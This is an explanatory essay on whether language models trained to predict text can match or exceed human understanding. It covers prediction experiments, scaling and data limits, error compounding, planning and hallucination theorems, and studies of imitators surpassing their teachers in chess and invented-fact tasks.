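*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models directly. In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer before they moved on. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant.

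Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Tokens are awkward units for people, because many are fragments of words, and the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. (Shannon's subject did so much better because single letters are far easier to guess, especially in the middle of a word.)

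Models learn to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, which is still not quite the same task as guessing the likeliest token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by the small model GPT-2, and gave the odds that the first was real. Shlegeris and colleagues used these odds to estimate the participants' loss, and it was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

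This second result is less certain. The participants could choose from only 11 sets of odds, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often poor at turning a hunch into a probability. The estimate is also based on just 120 passages. But the first experiment avoids most of these problems and supports the same conclusion.

People nevertheless wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate how likely each plausible one is. Remembering a huge number of names, phrases and facts also helps in predicting web text. A small model can therefore beat people at predicting text, the task it was trained on, without matching them at what we usually mean by understanding.

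This result does not necessarily refute Gwern's argument, which concerns a model that predicts as well as a person on every string of text, including dialogues and mathematics lessons. A model can predict better than a person on average and still fail badly where understanding matters most. Suppose it beats a person by 0.1 bits on each of 99 ordinary tokens but does 5 bits worse on one token that depends on reasoning. It is still 4.9 bits ahead over the 100 tokens.

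### What average loss says about understanding

When two models predict the same text in the same units, the one with the lower loss has usually learned more. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an older DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much data. By the formula, its loss should be only about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, or 0.03 on the refit. Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and did better on a wide range of other tests. A small drop in loss can evidently come with a large gain in ability, so a nearly flat loss curve doesn't show that models have almost stopped learning.

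We still can't tell from the size of the gain which abilities have improved. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training when text is scarce, describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks and also checks its conclusions on such tasks.

Two models can have the same average loss even if only one of them can diagnose a patient. In a medical case report of 5,000 characters that ends with a diagnosis, a model that can't interpret the symptoms might assign equal probability to ten diseases. A model that can identify the right one with certainty lowers its total loss by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is less than 0.001 bits per character. The first model could make up that difference by learning the journal's usual wording or the names of its regular contributors. To tell the two apart, we would have to look at the loss on the diagnosis itself,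 or ask for a diagnosis in cases that neither model has seen.

Reaching the floor would not mean that a model understood everything, since an ideal predictor of human writing would also reproduce people's mistakes. Part of the floor comes from missing information, as with a coin toss, and that part doesn't imply a lack of understanding.

Loss curves for base models also leave out the reinforcement learning that follows, which can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting web pages.

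## What might stop language models short of human understanding?

Loss curves can't show whether models will reach human understanding, so critics have looked for obstacles in what models can learn from text, how much text exists, how models write, and how much they can compute. An obstacle puts the ceiling below human level only if it limits language models more than it limits people.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

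In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model trained only on form, the visible or audible part of language, can't learn meaning because its data lack what it would need. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. On their account, understanding an expression means working out that intention.

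Bender and Koller use a story to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, and then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any objects, so it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she is the one making sense of the reply. Later a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help her. Bender and Koller put much the same question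 to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other, without ever seeing the things they write about. The paper argues that listening for longer would not let the octopus keep up the imitation, since people always have new things to say and it can't memorise a reply to all of them.

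Bender and Koller define meaning so that nothing a system learns from form alone counts as meaning. They also predict that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and this prediction is the part that matters for a ceiling. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about sticks and bears, but they were trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including books on knots, levers and animal behaviour. Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text is irrelevant, so the main question is whether enough descriptions of the world let a learner infer what they describe.

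Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the correct Java code on the website GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They say it would fail, because code does not include information about what happens when a computer executes it. Colleagues objected that GitHub is full of unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted this, but replied that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests.

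That reply seems weak, because a model can learn from a test without being told that it is one. If a test states that a function given 2 and 3 should return 5, the model lowers its loss by predicting the 5, and working out what the function does is a good way to predict it. Ordinary writing has similar clues, such as questions followed by answers, or a recipe followed by complaints about how the cake turned out. Much of the internet is therefore not pure form in the sense that the argument requires.

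An experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's, gives more direct evidence. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The next moves predicted by the model, later known as Othello-GPT, were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to identify the state of each square from the first model's internal activity, and the probe got the great majority of squares right.

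A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity to flip a disc on the represented board. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal in the altered position. The model had evidently learned something that worked like a board and used it to predict moves.

Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves fully determines the position, whereas a sentence about a coconut leaves out almost everything about the coconut. Bender and Koller accept that models can learn hidden structure such as grammar from form, and they could treat the internal board as more structure of that kind, still unconnected to real discs. The experiment still counts against the idea that predicting text requires only surface statistics.

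Even if the octopus argument is sound, it applies to few of the leading systems of 2026. Bender and Koller say it does not cover systems whose data link language to the world, for instance through photographs, and leading developers now train on images and sound as well as text. One of Bender and Koller's tests was to show a text-trained model a picture and ask how many dogs in it are jumping. Models trained on captioned images can answer questions of this sort.

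Learning mostly from recordings might still limit these systems. Bender and Koller cite evidence that young children need interaction to learn a language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after watching Mandarin television. Since a machine can take in vastly more recordings than a child, this evidence is at best suggestive about language models.

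### Will the text run out?

Even if text can teach a model enough to match human understanding, there may be too little of it. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training and allows for models training on the same text several times. At 0.8 English words per token, 300 trillion tokens is about 240 trillion words, which would take a person about 22 million years to get through at 30,000 words a day.

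Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same rate. The date depends on how much text developers use per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers train smaller models on more text because smaller models cost less to run. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3-70B used about ten times the recommended ratio. They calculated that training at 5 times the ratio would exhaust the stock by 2027, and training at 100 times would exhaust it by 2025.

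Their earlier forecast shows how uncertain such dates are. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Models also turned out to be able to train on the same text more than once without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on what developers know how to use.

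The forecast period has begun. Later coverage by the website Silicon Canals still relies on the 2024 estimate. Most leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock remains.

The scaling formula gives a rough idea of what a shortage would cost. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the loss due to limited data at 300 trillion tokens is

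410.7 / (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 ≈ 0.04 nats

Limited data added 0.16 to Chinchilla's loss, and by this measure the existing text is enough to remove about three quarters of that. The calculation extrapolates the formula to 600 times the largest dataset used to fit it. Villalobos and colleagues used the same formula to estimate what would happen if developers kept enlarging their models but trained them on a fixed 300 trillion tokens. The models would improve by about as much as a 100-fold increase in computation normally brings, and then level off.

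Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, is one proposed way around a shortage of training data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the output. A model that trains on its own unchecked writing gets no new information about the world and may reinforce its mistakes, whereas a checker adds information by separating the right attempts from the wrong ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and argues that machines should learn mainly from their own experience. But generated text cannot replace observations of patients with a disease that doctors have barely studied.

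Villalobos and colleagues also mention training models on other kinds of data and getting more out of each token. They expected some of these methods to succeed, since a data shortage would give developers reason to spend heavily on the problem.

A shortage of text could keep today's language models below human level in some subjects, because they need so much of it to learn. But a shortage can't limit every possible learner, since people learn from far less text.

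### Do small errors multiply?

Because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, one mistake could lead to others. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is well known for arguing that mistakes must build up in this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, credit him and several earlier researchers with versions of the argument. If every token has a probability ε of being wrong, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability

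P = (1 − ε)^L

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely right about 37% of the time and a 200-token answer about 13% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions don't hold for ordinary writing. It assumes only one sequence of tokens is right, although there are usually many good ways to finish a sentence. It also assumes every token has the same chance of error, whereas in a real proof most tokens are routine and the risk lies in a few decisions. Most importantly, it assumes every error is final, but a model that works through a problem in writing can detect a contradiction and go back. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the related point that a program wrapped around the model could check for errors and make it try a different step.

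Correction slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens but repairs 99% of its mistakes, one token in 10,000 leaves a lasting error. The model then gets a 100-token answer right 99% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer right only 37% of the time. Reliability on long answers therefore depends on how often a system makes errors it can't repair, and on whether developers can keep lowering that rate.

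METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has collected the best-known evidence on this. It gives models tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

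If each token had a 1% chance of leaving a lasting error, a model would have about a 50% chance of making one within its first 69 tokens. A programming task that takes a person several hours usually requires thousands of tokens, so models that complete such tasks must have a rate of lasting errors far below 1%, and that rate must have fallen quickly.

The exact horizons are less certain. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can score the result and the model often gets an error message when something goes wrong. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended research tasks got no such message when they chose a poor direction.

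A 50% success rate is also low for most work. If errors that a system doesn't recover from occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, a system that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks would reach 80% success only on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. LeCun's arithmetic about compounding errors still partly applies here. People make mistakes in long projects too, so they check their work, for example by testing bridges and proofreading books.

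### Can next-token training fail to teach planning?

The argument about multiplying errors assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that training can fail to achieve even this, which they think is a deeper problem.

During pre-training, a model predicts each token after seeing the correct text up to that point, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to expose a weakness in this method. Several separate chains of numbered points lead out from a central point. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because only one link leads back from each point. Working forwards, the model has to choose among all the paths at the first step, then only has to follow the links.

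In training, the model always sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it can get every later step right by looking up the next link, without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his trainer. Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn to plan only from the first step, and that single token provides very little guidance. If finding the first step requires a chain of five operations, with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 possible chains, and the model gets no credit for one that is nearly right.

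The researchers trained two transformers, including a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of exactly the same shape they did no better than guessing. With five paths to choose from, they found the right one about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

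The same models, even those trained from scratch, learned the puzzle when they had to write the path in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the answer during training, so that a model had to predict every step from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the task was too hard for the models to learn.

The model fails at a task a patient child could do, and more examples would not fix this. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the same problem affects fiction writing. An author may have to invent a character's past before writing the opening conflict, even though readers learn about it later. A model that always sees the opening first might never learn to plan this way. They acknowledge that this idea is hard to test.

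However, the models in the experiment had to answer at once. A model that first wrote the path backwards as rough working could then reverse it and give the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result does not contradict studies in which models learn hard problems from examples that include such working. But people rarely publish their rough working, so a model has to learn it from specially written examples or discover it through reinforcement learning.

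### What LeCun now objects to

In 2026, LeCun's public case has centred on the physical world. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun discusses three limits he sees in language models.

One possible obstacle is that language models are trained to predict everything in their input. This works for text because a model can give a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of a frame's details are unpredictable anyway. LeCun says cutting video into tokens and treating it like text does not work very well. He wants systems to learn a simplified description that leaves out the unpredictable details, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. If he is right, adding video to a language model's training data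 would do less to answer the octopus argument than one might hope.

He also wants a system to have a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts what will happen next. The system could then plan by predicting the results of different actions before choosing one. Finally, he objects that developers teach models by paying experts to write answers. Those answers can never cover every question, so a system that seemed brilliant may fail on a slightly unusual version of a familiar problem.

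Yann LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April that almost none of the AI systems that take actions can predict the results (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He called the industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In Paris in September, he said again that they were not a viable path to it (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

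GPT-6 Astra predicted some results of its actions in ARC Prize's games, but LeCun's doubts are harder to dismiss for physical work such as cooking or construction.

Part of the disagreement is about words. LeCun says there is "no search in a pure LLM", and he doesn't count systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best as pure LLMs. Amodei's claim allows for new training methods, so a system could prove him right without proving LeCun wrong. LeCun also told Manyika that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he expects this to take a long time. He said at Brown that in five years we might at best be convinced that we are on a good path. Like Amodei, he has money at stake, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

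### How much can a model compute before it answers?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it writes. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but the number of sequential steps per token stays the same however hard the question is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that if a transformer stores numbers with limited precision, as real ones do, every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve using a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ leaves out some quite simple tasks.

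A language model with enough layers can keep track of five cups through a short series of swaps in one pass. But probably no fixed number of layers is enough for every length of series, though this depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. A person couldn't track a long shuffle at a glance either, and would follow the swaps one at a time.

A model can do the same by writing down the order of the cups after each swap. It then only has to work out the effect of one more swap at a time, which is easy in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can carry out the cup task and any other process that moves between a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of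 that length, the transformer can solve every problem in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as practical for ordinary computers. Bachmann and Nagarajan list this work among the arguments in favour of next-token prediction.

The limit on a single pass therefore does not set a ceiling below human level for models that can write out their working before they answer, as current reasoning models do. But the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. In the path puzzle, the architecture could represent the solution, but ordinary training did not produce it. Writing out long working is also slow and takes a lot of computation.

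### Do models have to hallucinate?

Language models sometimes state fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can avoid them altogether. They define truth as a function that gives the one correct output for every possible input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

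The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a list of every model and a list of every question, and write the answers in a table. This small example has only three of each:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
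| Truth | no | yes | yes |

If we define the truth as the opposite of the bold answers on the diagonal, each model gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an endless list that includes every model at every stage of training. Xu and colleagues strengthen it by choosing, for each question in turn, a correct answer that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. This is possible when there are more than two answers to choose from. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

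*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats these arguments, although its proof of the infinite version contains a slip and contradicts each model only once. The paper also gives a proof based on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

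These theorems apply to a model with any architecture and any finite amount of training, as long as its answers are computable. But they make a strong assumption about the world, because Cantor's construction allows the truth to be any computable function, including one built to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues also assume that the model learns only from examples of inputs and correct outputs. They note that the theorem does not apply if the model can consult a database or use other outside knowledge, and that a model that refuses to answer does not hallucinate.

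The theorems also apply to people if a computer could in principle reproduce the process that produces their answers. If we replaced Model 1 with a doctor, the construction would produce a set of "truths" that she gets wrong, but we would learn nothing about her patients from it. Some real questions also defeat anyone who has to answer them. For example, both yes and no are wrong answers to "Will your answer to this question be no?" People might escape the theorems if human thought went beyond anything computable, but nobody has shown that it does.

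Some of the other limits apply at least as strongly to people. Xu and colleagues point out that any model whose running time grows only as a power of the input's length will fail when asked to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, because the number of strings doubles each time n rises by one. At n = 20 the list has more than a million entries, and few people would finish it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that a finite model can't store unlimited arbitrary facts, such as dates that follow no pattern. A brain has the same limit, and both people and models can look facts up.

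None of these proofs gives an error rate, so they are consistent with the claim in the title of a reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). A result by Kalai and Vempala, which Xu and colleagues discuss, is closer to practice. It gives a minimum hallucination rate for models whose probabilities match how often things are true, and implies that training a model to predict text well leads to some false statements even if all the training data are correct. This limit applies to models that always answer, and developers can reduce such errors by training a model to say when it doesn't know.

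## Can a model trained to imitate people surpass them?

A model that overcame all these obstacles might still not surpass people, because people wrote nearly everything it learned from. Many people think of base models the way they think of a forger, who can hope to match a painting but hardly to improve on it.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that this intuition confuses writing text with predicting it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever writes "8,633, 89, 97" only has to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and must find its factors to predict what comes next. If the primes had hundreds of digits, a computer could write the line in a fraction of a second, but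 no known method would let an ordinary computer predict the primes from their product in a reasonable time.

Less artificial texts have the same feature. A scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, whereas the model has to predict the result from the description of the method. Yudkowsky quotes Sutskever as saying that a model learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Yudkowsky similarly argues that an actor who knows someone well enough to predict every mistake they make could play them convincingly without being as error-prone.

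One commenter reported that examples like Yudkowsky's had changed the minds of skilled Google engineers, who had assumed that networks "have to cap out at human-level intelligence". The argument refutes that assumption, because a model can keep lowering its loss long after it predicts text better than any person. But it doesn't show how far a real model will get.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a predictor could in the limit become much smarter than people. He added that the loss alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking. It might do its own reasoning to predict what people will write, or reason only by predicting the steps a person would write down.

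Christiano suggested a way to test whether a model relies on copying human reasoning. We could ask it to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability must come from copying steps that people worked out. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, but thought copying human steps would be more useful for most paid work. A model that depended on copied steps would be less useful on problems that people have no good method for solving.

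He also questioned how much we can infer about a model from the difficulty of a task it does imperfectly. If you could see your opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors in advance, but only encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, yet anyone can win a third of the time by guessing. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that brains also try to predict sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison. Neither people nor models come close to perfect prediction, so Kulveit thought it more useful to ask how each uses its limited resources.

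A commenter called titotal predicted that a far more advanced model trained on every human chess game, but none played by computers, would learn to play like a person, and that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that a game's record can state the winner before it lists the moves, so someone could ask the model to continue a game that White wins.

To see why this might help, suppose players with White choose each of two moves half the time, and White wins 60% of games after the first move and 20% after the second. The first move then appears in 75% of the games White won, so a model that predicts a White win will give that move a higher probability. Titotal accepted that such a model might one day beat the best human player, but thought it would still be matching patterns in human games.

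### Five ways to beat the people you copy

Cunningham's five mechanisms are noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Noise is the simplest. People give different answers to the same question, and if their errors are independent, much of the error cancels out in the average. If 25 people are each typically off by 10, with no shared tendency to guess too high or too low, their average is typically off by only 2. A model that has learned to give the average answer gets this benefit.

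Specialisation can help a model surpass the people it imitates, because people tend to write about what they know. The model therefore answers a question about water like a hydrologist and one about insects like an entomologist. If children's doctors label the scans of children and vets label the scans of animals, a model trained on both could outperform any single radiologist. Specialisation doesn't help when the people who write most about a subject know least about it, which Cunningham suspects is true of conspiracy theories.

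Interpolation means filling the gaps between what different people know. If one person has measured the elevation at the western end of a valley and another at the eastern end, a model that learns from both can estimate the elevation in the middle better than either person could. Cunningham's evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 wrote fairly good Catalan after seeing only about 35 million words of it, so it could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. He had not yet found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could.

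Priors are the assumptions a learner brings to its data. Astronomers' records might contain a cycle that nobody has noticed, and a model with priors better suited to finding cycles could use it to predict the next observation. Its answer would depend on how the request was worded. The model would answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but it would give its own best prediction if asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Cunningham knew of no language model that had surpassed people in this way, but he cites research from the 1950s onwards in which simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgements than experts did.

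Many readers can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's judgements of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted. The training also went beyond imitation by rewarding the model for summaries that people would rate highly.

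| Mechanism | Source of the advantage | Strongest test it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Individual errors cancel out | Strong: beats the best single person |
| Specialisation | Each answer comes from people who know the subject | Strong: beats the best single person |
| Interpolation | Knowledge from different people fills a gap | Super-strong: beats the best human answer to each question |
| Priors | The model finds a pattern that people missed | Super-strong |
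| Tacit knowledge | The model uses knowledge that people can't express | Super-strong |

The table follows Cunningham's classification, which is slightly too strict about noise, because an average of people's guesses can be more accurate than every individual guess. An average is less likely to do this in a large crowd, where somebody will usually be very close by luck. Specialisation can at best match the best human answer to each question, which is technically enough to pass the super-strong test.

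### Why the most common answer can beat every expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the noise mechanism into mathematical form. They suppose that *k* experts produced the training data, and write R for the average reward, or score, that someone's answers earn. The model transcends the experts if

R(model) > the highest R of any single expert

This is Cunningham's strong test, except that the score can measure anything, including success at chess.

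Zhang and colleagues assume that the model has unlimited data and learns perfectly, and that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model then learns the average of the experts' probabilities. If one expert would play a certain move 80% of the time and another would play it 40% of the time, the model gives it 60%. In plain sampling, the model picks its answers according to these probabilities, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores:

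R(model) = (1/*k*) × Σ R(expert *i*)

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so under these assumptions a model that samples plainly can't beat its best teacher, and the forger intuition is correct.

Instead of sampling plainly, developers can adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its learned probabilities. At 0.5, the usual software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives one move 60% and four others 10% each, this raises the first move's chance to 90%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely answer. Because its probabilities are an average over the experts, this amounts to a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when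 always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert.

Always choosing the most common move removes errors that players make separately but reinforces errors they share. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in a position and the rest scatter across several others. A model that samples moves in the same proportions as the players is right 60% of the time, while one that always chooses the most common move is right every time. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, always choosing the most common move is wrong every time, while sampling would at least sometimes find the right one.

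The right move can win the vote without a majority. Suppose two experts each play the right move 40% of the time, and otherwise the first always makes one mistake and the second always makes a different one. On average, the right move gets 40% and each mistake gets 30%, so the right move wins even though both experts usually get it wrong.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

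The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. A player with a 500-point advantage should score roughly 95% against the weaker player. The gains came mainly from a few positions. In a sample of games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points on some moves. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

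The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as stronger players were included, so voting had fewer individual errors to remove. This comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions, which rarely recur. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500, which is also where the two successful models stopped.

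Other networks without search have become much stronger by training on different data. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 after training on Stockfish's evaluations of moves. Badanin's own transformer, with 210 million parameters, learned from over a billion games between people rated at least 1800. It always plays its highest-scoring legal move. Further training on games by players rated 2200 and above raised its rating only from 1837 to 1890, on a Stockfish-based scale that is not comparable with Lichess ratings. Badanin describes it as far weaker than programs that search ahead. So far, titotal's prediction about imitators and Stockfish looks right.

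Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the mechanism, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the models' training data. They warn that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not, or reason in new ways.

A later chess study supports Yudkowsky's point about the actor. Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and plays the best move when set to a high one. The study used probes, as in the Othello experiment, to look in the model's internal activity for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate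 whatever the rating, so the model still represented the threats it failed to act on.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns its internal activity into moves. At settings below 1200, it then found the best move in 82.8% of positions, up from 14.4%. An imitator's mistakes can therefore hide much of its ability. But Maia-2 had learned from players at every level, and the researchers chose positions that it could already solve at its highest setting. Their result shows that the model can play better than the weak players it imitates, but it doesn't show that the model can surpass the strong ones.

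### What if the experts know different things?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the experts it imitates: denoising, selection and generalisation. Denoising is the voting already described. Selection is close to Cunningham's specialisation, and generalisation is close to his interpolation.

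Selection can work even with plain sampling. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions, both score 50%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model trained on their writing also scores 50% with plain sampling. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on the subject they know less about, the model scores 26%.

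For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that plain sampling can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the chance that the expert is the one who answered it in the training data, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition, which is necessary but not sufficient, is that each expert tends to write more on the questions they answer better.

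Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with a large set of invented facts. They took the structure of a real database, replaced its people and places with fictional names so that the models couldn't already know the answers, and created simulated experts who each had some true beliefs and some false ones. They then trained language models on short paragraphs that the experts wrote.

In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew about 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. GPT-2, trained on their paragraphs, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than a single expert. In the selection test, the experts knew about different areas and mostly wrote about those. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

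Generalisation was harder. Each question required two facts, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born, and no single expert knew both. A newer model with a billion parameters learned almost all the separate facts, and the researchers also gave it 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single expert. It answered 34% of the questions that combined facts from different experts correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Describing the separate facts in more varied wording raised its score to 37%.

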